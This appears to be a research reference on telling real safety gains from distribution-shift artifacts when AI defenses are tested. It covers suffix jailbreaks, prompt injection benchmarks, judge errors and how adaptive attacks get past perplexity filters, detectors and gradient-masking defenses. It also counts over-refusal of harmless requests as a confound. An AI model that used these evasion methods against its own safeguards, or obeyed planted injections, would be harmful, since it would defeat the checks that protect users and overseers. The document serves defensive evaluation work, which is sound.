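# Telling real safety mechanisms from distribution shift in tests of AI defenses

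## The question, and two explanations for one result

Companies and researchers protect AI systems against deliberate misuse with defenses such as extra safety training, filters on inputs or outputs, and instructions placed around a user's request. To test a defense, they attack the system with and without it and compare how often the attacks succeed. If the success rate collapses with the defense in place, there are two possible explanations. The defense may check something that matters, such as whether a request is harmful, so that attackers now have to get past the check. Or it may only have changed the conditions the attacks were tuned for, which adding a sentence to the prompt or rounding the model's weights can do. In that case the old attacks fail, but the system is about as easy to break as before, because an attacker who repeats the search on the new system finds new attacks.

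Both explanations predict the same first result, so separating them takes further evidence.

### Attacks, and what the attacker knows

The field developed around image classifiers and the adversarial example, a slightly altered input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. For a classifier f and a natural input x with true label y, an adversarial example is an input x′ for which the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y.

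Large language models brought two more kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, users try to get output that the model's designer wants it to withhold. Some jailbreaks are suffix attacks, which use automated search to find a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to add to the end of a harmful request. Others are semantic jailbreaks, which are written in ordinary fluent language and work through their meaning or framing. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that the system processes for a user, such as a web page or an e-mail. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes the goal as making the model complete the outsider's task instead of the user's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of attack by whose intent they defy, the designer's in a jailbreak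 and the user's in a prompt injection.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. With white-box access, they know its architecture and weights, can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would raise or lower a score. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between black-box systems that return a probability for each possible token and those that return only the finished text.

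A stored attack is an input that somebody made earlier, usually against another system or an undefended one, and that a tester replays unchanged. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or searches for against the defended system itself, using knowledge of the defense or feedback from it. Running an off-the-shelf search on the defended system counts as adaptive under this definition, but Nasr and colleagues also want the attacker to change strategy to suit the defense and devote substantial resources to doing so. Tramèr and colleagues similarly complained that developers of image defenses often reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defense, without considering how it should change for the new one.

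### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Counting attempts gives a very different number from counting tasks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates, despite the name, generally count goals achieved rather than successful attacks. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same number of attempts on both sides.

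It also needs a trustworthy judge, meaning the person, keyword list or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded on 144 of 150 request-and-model pairs when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and on 4 of 150 when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Part of the reason is that, on one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

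Judge errors can make a defense appear to reduce attack success when it doesn't. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which half the attacks truly succeed on each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. A defense that changed only the style of the answers could therefore lower the measured rate by 14 points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges did no better on average than a coin flip on the kinds of output that attacks produce. It also warns that defenses which train a model to emit unreadable text in response to unsafe content may degrade judging further.

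### How a search fits an attack to one system

The standard search for an adversarial image starts at the natural input and repeats one step:

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · normalize(∇L(x_i, y)))

Here L is a loss that is large when the classifier is wrong, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, α is now the step size, and Proj pulls the result back to within the permitted distance of the original input. Each step uses the gradient of one network with a particular set of weights. The gradient also depends on any randomness in the system. If the system adds fresh noise to each input, a gradient computed with one draw of the noise may point the wrong way on the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws. Without averaging, the search fits its attack to noise that will never recur.

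Suffix attacks adapt the idea to text. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swap that most raises the probability of a compliant opening. Nasr and colleagues report that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a 20-token suffix. Those 256,000 queries all go to one model, so the resulting suffix depends a good deal on the specifics of that model.

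Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, deleted parts of the input in turn and measured how much each deletion changed the model's guess about the intent of the request. In one example, a suffix fitted to Llama-2-7B-Chat accounted for 63% of the total influence on that model, but only 35% on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share on the 7B model to 40%. This measure is indirect, but the success rates agree with it. GCG suffixes fitted to the smaller model got past the larger one on only 1.4% of 520 harmful requests. A different attack, built around replacing words with near-synonyms, got past the larger model on every request, at least by a count of missing refusal phrases.

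Small changes to the text can be enough. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which introduced a defense that randomly changes the input, reported that altering 10% of the characters in a suffix could push the suffix's success rate below 1%. Prompt format also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) studied an artificially simple rule that forbids an output if and only if it contains the word "purple". They took models trained not to break the rule and searched for suffixes that made them break it. They then tried a wrapper, which is text or processing placed around a user's input before the model answers it. Their wrapper was four sample questions with refusals.

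On the open model Vicuna, the wrapper blocked 100% of the prompts carrying stored suffixes, while the bare model blocked at most 3.5%. When Kim and colleagues repeated the suffix search with the wrapper in place, it blocked only 6.7%. On two other models, the same wrapper blocked almost none of the stored suffixes (0% and 1.8%). If the sample refusals taught a model to recognize forbidden requests, it is hard to see why they worked so well on Vicuna and so badly on the other two. A lucky mismatch between Vicuna's new prompt and the old suffixes explains the pattern better.

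Some attacks are less brittle. The suffixes that reached 1.4% on Llama-2-13B-Chat reached 92.3% on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes suffixes that fail on the request the search built them for but succeed on others. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak was on its source model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Rewording can also leave the results of plain-language attacks unchanged. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AI coding agents in automated software pipelines, tried ten paraphrases of each of two injections. Like the originals, all of them worked in a configuration file and failed in the description of a code change,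 though that was one run each on one model. The size of the problem therefore depends on the attack, and a tester cannot assume it in advance.

### Splitting the gain in two

The decomposition that follows is this reference's own. Published papers often report the numbers that go into it, but not under these names; the before-and-after comparisons of Kim and colleagues come closest. Write S(D, a) for the success rate of attack a against a system with defense D. Let a₀ be the attack found on the undefended system, and a_D the best attack known after the same search has run on the defended one. Then:

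- Apparent gain = S(none, a₀) − S(D, a₀)
- Retained gain = S(none, a₀) − S(D, a_D)
- Distribution-shift artifact = apparent gain − retained gain = S(D, a_D) − S(D, a₀)

The undefended rate cancels in the last line, so the artifact equals the attack success that re-tuning recovers. It cannot be negative, because a₀ is always among the known attacks. If the search finds nothing better, a_D is a₀ and the artifact is zero. "Distribution shift" also commonly means that a detector meets inputs unlike its training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers of malicious prompts on unseen datasets, treats that as separate from resistance to a determined attacker. In the artifact, the shift is in the system, which differs from the one the attack was tuned against.

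In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 100 harmful tasks, with one attempt per task. The real wrapper contains an instruction to think about safety first. The sham control is a wrapper of the same form and length that replaces this instruction with something unrelated to safety, such as a remark about punctuation.

| System (invented figures) | Tasks won by stored attacks | Tasks won after re-tuning |
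|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 80 | n/a |
| Real wrapper | 10 | 70 |
| Sham wrapper | 15 | 78 |

The real wrapper has an apparent gain of 80 − 10 = 70 points and a retained gain of 80 − 70 = 10, so the artifact is 60. The sham wrapper has an apparent gain of 65, a retained gain of 2 and an artifact of 63. The difference between the retained gains, 10 − 2 = 8 points, comes from the real wrapper's content. A developer who saw only the results on the stored attacks would have reported a gain of 70 points.

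Even the 8-point difference between 70 and 78 could fairly easily be due to chance, because with 100 tasks in each condition and independent samples, its standard error is about 6 points. The subtraction is also valid only if the two wrappers differ in content alone and the search was equally thorough against both.

The scheme's weak point is that its result depends on how hard the search tries. The retained gain is only an upper limit, because someone might later find a better attack. The search budget matters too. On one of the models that Kim and colleagues attacked, the search needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps before any defensive training. After two rounds of defensive training, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, and with those it reduced the share of blocked prompts to 8.7%. A tester who had kept to the original budget would probably have reported a robust model. Nasr and colleagues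 would give the attacker ample computing power, because a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors offers no real computational security. That seems right for judging whether a defense holds at all. But making attacks harder is still useful for a system whose attackers are mostly casual, so it makes sense to report the budget next to the retained gain.

### Surviving re-tuning and being caused by checking

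The decomposition can show whether the gain survives re-tuning, but not whether it comes from the defense checking something. People often treat these as the same question.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, makes the difference easy to see because it adds no filter, instruction or safety training. In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) attacked Vicuna 13B with 56 requests, replayed the attacks on a version compressed with AWQ, and then ran the attack methods from scratch on that version. PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise jailbreaks, and AutoDAN evolves them with a genetic algorithm. The first three columns give the percentage of requests on which human annotators judged the attack successful, and the last three apply the decomposition, in percentage points.

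| Attack | Original model | Replayed on compressed | Re-run on compressed | Apparent gain | Retained gain | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 28.5 | 8.9 | 19.6 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 71.4 | 92.9 | 28.6 | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 42.9 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |

Compression does not check requests for harm, yet it produced apparent safety gains of 28 to 50 points. Plain requests with no attack succeeded on 44.6% of tasks after compression, up from 33.9%, so the model was not safer in any ordinary sense. Most of the gain against PAIR and AutoDAN disappears when the attacks are re-tuned. More than half of the gain against GCG survives, but this should not be credited to recognition of harm. Perhaps GCG's search works less well on compressed weights. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019)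 reported something similar for image classifiers. Quantization protected poorly against known attacks, although stored adversarial examples transferred poorly between versions, and one form of quantization caused gradient masking (useless gradients that make a system look robust).

A suffix can apparently be specific to the rounding itself. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, searched for a suffix that would make a 4-bit version of the small model Qwen3-4B comply while the full-precision version refused. On 426 new requests, the suffix raised compliance from 44.1% to 46.2% in the 4-bit version and lowered it from 35.9% to 32.6% in the full-precision version. The effect is modest, as they say, but replaying this suffix on the full-precision model would make that model look slightly safer than it does with no attack.

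The reverse case, a real check that is weak, causes confusion just as often. Perplexity filters inspect the input, using a language model to measure how improbable the text is, and reject gibberish. In the "purple" experiments, one such filter caught every stored suffix on three models. Against attacks adapted to the filter, the share of prompts blocked fell to 0%, 6.7% and 24.2%. The filter worked as designed, but improbable wording is only a proxy for a forbidden output, and an attacker can change the wording. A filter that rejects any output containing "purple" enforces that rule against any attack, but nobody has such a clear definition for real harms.

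Finally, a safety measure can hold up very well without checking anything. An assistant that cannot send e-mail cannot leak a file by e-mail, however cleverly an attacker words the injection. An engineer who wants a secure product may be content with that, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to apply the result to another system or claims that a model has learned to recognize danger. The cause also matters when a defense fails. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined, but declined to say that the underlying techniques had no merit, since other versions might still improve robustness.

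### Over-refusal, a third explanation

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero against both stored and re-tuned attacks. Its artifact is zero and its retained gain is as large as possible, so it would be the perfect defense by the decomposition alone. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* to argue that every evaluation of a defense must include usefulness.

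Milder forms are harder to spot. A defense can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by making a model more reluctant to answer requests of any kind. Attack success then falls even though the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Kim and colleagues saw over-refusal when they used a classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, as an output filter on SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension test. The classifier rejected 64.3% of one model's answers and cut the model's score from 51.7% to 16.8%.

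A sham control does not rule this out. In the invented example, the 8 points that remain after subtracting the sham wrapper's effect come from the words about safety, but those words might have helped the model recognize harmful requests or just made it refuse more often. Evaluators can check by sending harmless requests through the same wrappers, including some that resemble harmful ones on the surface, and counting the refusals. If the model refused 8 more harmless requests in every 100 with the safety wrapper than with the sham, the case for better recognition would be very weak. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that evaluators report false positives and lost usefulness alongside attack success for every defense, and test with attackers who know the defense.

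## Tests with stored attacks

The easiest way to test a defense is to replay existing attacks. Public benchmarks supply harmful tasks, a standard way to score the results, and often the attacks themselves. They make it easy to measure a defense's apparent gain, but the result depends on much more than the defense.

### How a benchmark run works

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a common test for jailbreaks, after finding at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. It lists 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve an image. An attack method generates prompts meant to produce each behavior, and the target model answers them in up to 512 tokens, always taking its most probable next token. The attack success rate is the share of prompts whose answers a judge counts as successes. For most behaviors, the judge is a language model fine-tuned for the job.

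A HarmBench test can use new or stored attacks, depending on where the prompts come from. Some of the benchmark's 18 attack methods, including GCG, can search for prompts against the target model itself. Others use prompts from elsewhere, such as jailbreaks written by people or suffixes found on other models. A tester who uses only the second group, or who reuses prompts from an earlier run, is testing with stored attacks. Even a new search with one method doesn't show how well a model resists other methods. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG. When they ran GCG against it, the attack succeeded on 5.9% of prompts, compared with 30.2% on Llama 2 13B Chat. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR.

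*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. It tests agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools, in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarizing the day's appointments, with an attacker's task, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The test program inserts the injection into placeholders in the simulated e-mails, files and web pages before the agent reads them. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment for signs that the attack succeeded, such as a sent message or a transfer of money. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The first version had 629 pairs of tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts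 the current number at over 900.

A low success rate on either benchmark shows that few of these particular attacks worked, but not why. In AgentDojo, the agent may be too incompetent to carry out the attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, and weaker ones often accepted the injection but then failed at the attacker's task. To check whether the agent can do the attacker's tasks at all, AgentDojo also gives them to it as ordinary requests. HarmBench deals with the problem by counting any clear attempt at the behavior as a success, so a malicious program counts even if it doesn't run.

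A defense's apparent success may also come from the underlying model. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed jailbreaks against agents and tested several defenses. They point out that recent models refuse many harmful requests without a defense, so they want evaluators to report what a defense adds to those refusals. They also found that a harmless final answer can hide unsafe behavior earlier in the agent's planning, memory or tool use.

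Even the wording of a stored attack can greatly affect how often it succeeds. AgentDojo's standard injection is a fixed text, presented as an important message, that tells the agent to do the attacker's task first. Without any names in it, the text succeeded in 45.8% of tests on GPT-4o. When it addressed the model as "Claude", it succeeded in 23.7%, and when it got the user's name wrong, in 23.2%. A saved injection that addresses one model by name could therefore lose about half its successes when replayed on another, even with no defense in place. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a weak defense that stops any given attack. They intended AgentDojo as a framework to which researchers would keep adding attacks adapted to new defenses.

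### Suffixes that break when disturbed

Suffix attacks may be so fragile partly because of how they work. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG suffixes depend on their influence on the few formatting tokens just before the answer. A defense that disturbs the string can stop the attack without examining what the user asked for.

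*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), an early set of experiments, shows this well, partly because it includes the right comparisons. It tested simple defenses, most of them modeled on earlier work with images, against 20-token suffixes that GCG had already fitted to two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B.

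The first was a perplexity filter. For a prompt of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the filter computes

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. It rejects the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value for any plain request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. All of those requests therefore passed the filter by construction. Once they carried suffixes, no more than 1% passed on any of five models. The filter was nearly perfect at catching suffixes and had no ability at all to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% in a version that checked ten tokens at a time.

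The second defense had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it. Attack success fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna, from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, and only from 96% to 88% on Alpaca-7B. With no suffix and no defense, plain harmful requests succeeded 5%, 31% and 95% of the time on the same models. Paraphrasing removed the suffix but kept the request, so each model responded roughly as it would have to the plain request. Alpaca ended slightly below its plain rate because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. That small drop is the only part of the result that looks like recognition of harm, and it came from GPT-3.5's safety training, not from the target model.

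Retokenization, the third defense, doesn't change the text but splits it into smaller tokens. "Studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The table gives success rates in percent when the tokenizer randomly skipped 40% of the steps that join small pieces into larger ones.

| Model | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, split tokens | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, split tokens |
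|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

Retokenization has an apparent gain of 27 points on Vicuna and 43 on Guanaco against the stored suffixes. But with it, both models also complied more often with plain harmful requests. These increases are small, but Jain and colleagues saw the same tendency when they varied the amount of splitting. They suggested that models trained to refuse normally tokenized requests do so less reliably when the tokens look unfamiliar. On Falcon, which was not used in the search for the suffixes, harmful requests succeeded less often with a suffix than without one, so there was no working attack for the defense to stop.

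Jain and colleagues tried to adapt their attacks. When they made GCG favor low perplexity as well as compliance, it worked no better than a plain request, and the ten-token filter still caught it about 80% of the time. They took this as a sign that methods of searching for attack text were weak, and said that might change quickly or not at all. They had more success against paraphrasing. Given full access to a paraphrasing model, they found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly.

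The "purple" experiments have since shown how well adapted attacks can evade a perplexity filter. By 2025, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) described low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks, which many jailbreak methods already met implicitly. A developer who replays gibberish suffixes from 2023 against a perplexity filter is therefore testing it with the attacks least likely to get past it.

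### Detectors that have seen the benchmark's relatives

Detectors, which classify prompts as malicious or harmless, have a related problem because their developers train and test them on collections of stored prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, the tester mixes all the collections, trains on four fifths of the prompts and tests on the remaining fifth, then repeats this until every fifth has been used for testing. Almost every test prompt is then very similar to some prompts in the training data.

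*When Benchmarks Lie* compares ordinary cross-validation with leaving out a whole dataset at a time. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, and trains simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. It scores them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Under ordinary cross-validation, the AUC was at least 0.996 on every model. When the test dataset was left out of training, the AUC was between 0.829 and 0.920, a drop of 8.0 to 16.5 points.

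Results for single datasets varied much more. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections against agents, without having trained on any of them, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer would not see this difference in an average over familiar datasets.

The study's explanation is that classifiers partly learn to recognize where a prompt came from. Most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing the source often gives away the answer, and a second classifier could name the source 96.6% of the time. To look for such shortcuts, the study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. For feature j it computed

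r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets)

where w_j is the weight that the classifier gives the feature. An r_j near 1 means that the feature stays useful whichever dataset is missing. Values of 0.5 or less marked a shortcut. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. Other reasonable cut-offs would give anything from 14% to 56%.

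The overestimate is better established than its cause. Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The paper does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets do not fully explain it either, since an accuracy gap of 12.5 points remained among five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts.

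Detectors already on the market show similar failures. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested one detector from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a clean benchmark of direct injections, then kept that threshold while switching the attacks to jailbreaks and to instructions planted in e-mails and tables. Between 1% and 97% of attacks got through, depending on the detector and the type of attack.

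On average, the detectors also rated the attacks they missed as harmless with a probability of at least 0.99. Calibration error, a common check of such probabilities, compares them with how often the predictions turn out right. On planted scams and misinformation, one detector had a calibration error of 0.06 over all inputs, which would normally count as good, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. This test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so even total confidence in 60 wrong answers could add only 60/838, or about 0.07, to the overall error. In real use, where attacks are probably much rarer, the same failure would be even harder to see in the overall error.

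A controlled experiment by Biswas found that the detectors missed attacks because they responded to harmful-sounding content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. All three passed, with high confidence, injections that made a model do something odd but harmless-looking, such as answering in code. Such a detector can do very well on stored attacks that happen to sound dangerous. Attackers can also reword their injections to sound innocent, which is a problem even for a detector that generalizes well across stored datasets.

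### Harmless text that undoes a defense

So far, a change of conditions has mostly made stored attacks weaker or detectors look better, but it can also make a defense fail. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection in long documents, where the model had to review a paper, screen a résumé, review code or summarize an e-mail thread. Two of the defenses it tested were MetaSecAlign 8B and PromptLocate. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. PromptLocate finds and deletes the injected passage after a separate detector flags an input. On three older benchmarks with short inputs, including AgentDojo, attacks against both defenses had success rates of 0.00 or 0.01.

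The most informative experiment used the same injection each time, which told the model to give a paper a high rating. It varied only how much of the paper surrounded the injection, apart from a slight change to the instructions so that the model would judge only the parts it received. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Text around the injection | No defense | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
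|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Abstract and two sections | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Full paper | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Most of MetaSecAlign's protection disappeared even though nobody re-tuned the attack. With about 100 papers per condition, the small differences between the first two rows could be chance, but the jump in the last row is far too large to be.

The last row may not be a strict like-for-like comparison, because its figures are identical, for every defense, to the averages over all four LongPIBench tasks. Elsewhere in the same study, the results for paper review alone are 0.56 for PromptLocate and 1.00 for MetaSecAlign, which would make the collapse larger. Liu and colleagues do not know what causes the collapse. Long documents may dilute whatever signal the defense relies on, or the position of the injection relative to the user's instructions may matter.

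The success rate also depends on the surrounding text, which the decomposition into apparent and retained gain leaves out. That text therefore has to be the same in every measurement. Otherwise a developer could test stored attacks in short prompts and re-tuned attacks in long ones, then blame re-tuning for a loss that the extra text caused. A test in which re-tuning doesn't help the attacker may also be weak evidence of how the defense performs in a product that handles longer documents.

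### How far the judge decides the result

Changing only the judge changed the measured success rate of Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack from 96.0% under keyword matching to 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a written rubric. The attack ranked first of eight under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric. A team that measured an undefended model by keyword matching and a defended one by the rubric could report a gain of 93 percentage points even if the defense did nothing.

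No judge was strictest throughout, so a tester can't be safe simply by picking the strictest one. An attack that hides the request in a nested story scored 0 out of 150 under the classifier and 56 out of 150 under the rubric. The judges partly measured different things, and they also differed in how they selected among several answers to the same request. The study covers only three small models and 50 requests, and nobody had checked its rubric-based evaluator against human labels for this purpose. It shows that the choice of judge matters, but it doesn't establish which of the three rates is closest to the truth.

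Some judging errors are easy to anticipate. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on answers that began with a refusal and then complied, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many judges from earlier work failed these tests. They also found that, under the older keyword methods, changing the permitted answer length could change attack success rates by up to 30%. A defense that only made answers shorter or longer could therefore seem to change a model's safety.

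Even with a correct judge, an attack's success rate can be misleading if the forbidden result also occurs without an attack. In the code-review task of Liu and colleagues, an attack succeeded if the model approved a code change. GPT-4o approved 27% of changes when the code contained no injection and 27% when it contained the simplest one, so that injection had a measured success rate of 27% even though it did not raise the approval rate.

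The number of attempts also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B once each, all three judges counted no successes. After 100 answers to each request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of these successes were incoherent text that the judges wrongly counted as help, an error that becomes more likely with more answers. But the hand count suggests that many were real, and a benchmark that sends each request only once would have missed them all.

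### What a replay can establish

Stored attacks give much stronger evidence against a defense than for it. Since S(D, a₀) cannot exceed S(D, a_D), replaying a stored attack gives a lower bound on the defended system's vulnerability, apart from sampling and judging errors. If a simple, fixed injection succeeds against MetaSecAlign 8B in most long documents, the defense is inadequate for that use, and no further search is needed to show it. If the same injection fails in short documents, the lower bound is close to zero, and the true vulnerability could be anywhere above it.

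A low attack success rate supports a narrower claim, that the system resists these attacks when people reuse them unchanged. This matters because many would-be attackers presumably copy a jailbreak from the internet and give up if it fails, and because developers need a quick way to check that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. For these purposes, a perplexity filter that stops 99% of stored suffixes is useful, provided that users can tolerate the false alarms.

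Testers can also learn more from a replay with little extra work. Jain and colleagues reported how often each model complied with plain harmful requests, and without those rates their paraphrasing results would have been easy to misread. Running those requests with and without the defense shows whether the defense does anything beyond breaking the attack string. Varying the length of the surrounding text would have exposed the weakness that Liu and colleagues found. However, none of these additions measures the retained gain.

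## Re-attacking the defenses of image classifiers

Measuring a retained gain requires attacking the defended system itself. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with image classifiers. Since 2017, they have repeatedly taken published defenses, designed new attacks for each, and compared the results with what the developers reported.

In most of these studies, the attacker may change each color value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most a fixed amount, usually 0.031 (about 8 of the 255 steps on the usual digital scale). The studies report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate per image is 100% minus the robust accuracy, if images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack count as successes. The images mostly come from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs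 in 10 and 100 classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs).

### Ten detectors that recognized old attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial images. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained weights. The unaware attacker creates images to fool the classifier alone, so this part of the study tests the detectors with stored attacks.

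Two of the detectors were neural networks trained on adversarial images. On MNIST they caught 98.5% and 98% of stored attacks. When Carlini and Wagner searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, they succeeded every time, though they had to change the images slightly more. The average distance between the original and altered images rose from 2.05 with no defense to 2.26 and 2.31 with the two detectors, increases of about 10% and 13%.

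Another detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation in the dataset they explain. The detector checked for unusual weight on the last patterns, which adversarial digits tended to have. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edges of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and standard attacks left small values there. The difference was real, but it came from how MNIST was made. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could avoid detection on MNIST by changing only the earlier patterns.

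The strongest of the ten detectors shows how easily an adaptive attack can fail because of its own design. This detector ran the network 30 times, each time with randomly chosen units switched off, and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 75% of stored attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the detector retained a large gain. Carlini and Wagner found that the quantity they were optimizing varied too widely in size for the search to work. They then searched for one image that fooled many fixed versions of the randomized network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time.

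With that detector, attackers still had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as without it, although people could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten defenses that they had not completely broken. Most of the others added little or no robustness, and one that helped on MNIST was useless on CIFAR-10.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

By the following year, more developers were testing their defenses against attackers with full access, but many of the new defenses interfered with the gradients that those attackers relied on. This problem is generally called gradient masking. The model has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, although adversarial examples exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three kinds of "obfuscated gradients", its term for gradient masking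 caused by the design of the defense itself.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. For example, a defense might round a pixel x to the nearest tenth, g(x), before classifying it. The classifier computes the score f(u) = 10u − 6.5, where u = g(x), and answers "bright" if the score is positive and "dark" otherwise. At x = 0.62, the rounded value is 0.6 and the score is −0.5, so the answer is "dark". The attacker wants the answer "bright" and may change x by up to 0.05.

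Small changes to x don't change the rounded value, so the slope of g at 0.62 is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is 10 × 0 = 0, so a gradient search never moves. But the system isn't robust. At x = 0.66, well within the limit, the rounded value is 0.7, the score is 0.5 and the answer is "bright".

The remedy is to run the real defense forwards, but to replace the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g leaves its input nearly unchanged, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. The gradient at an input x̂ is then approximately

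∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

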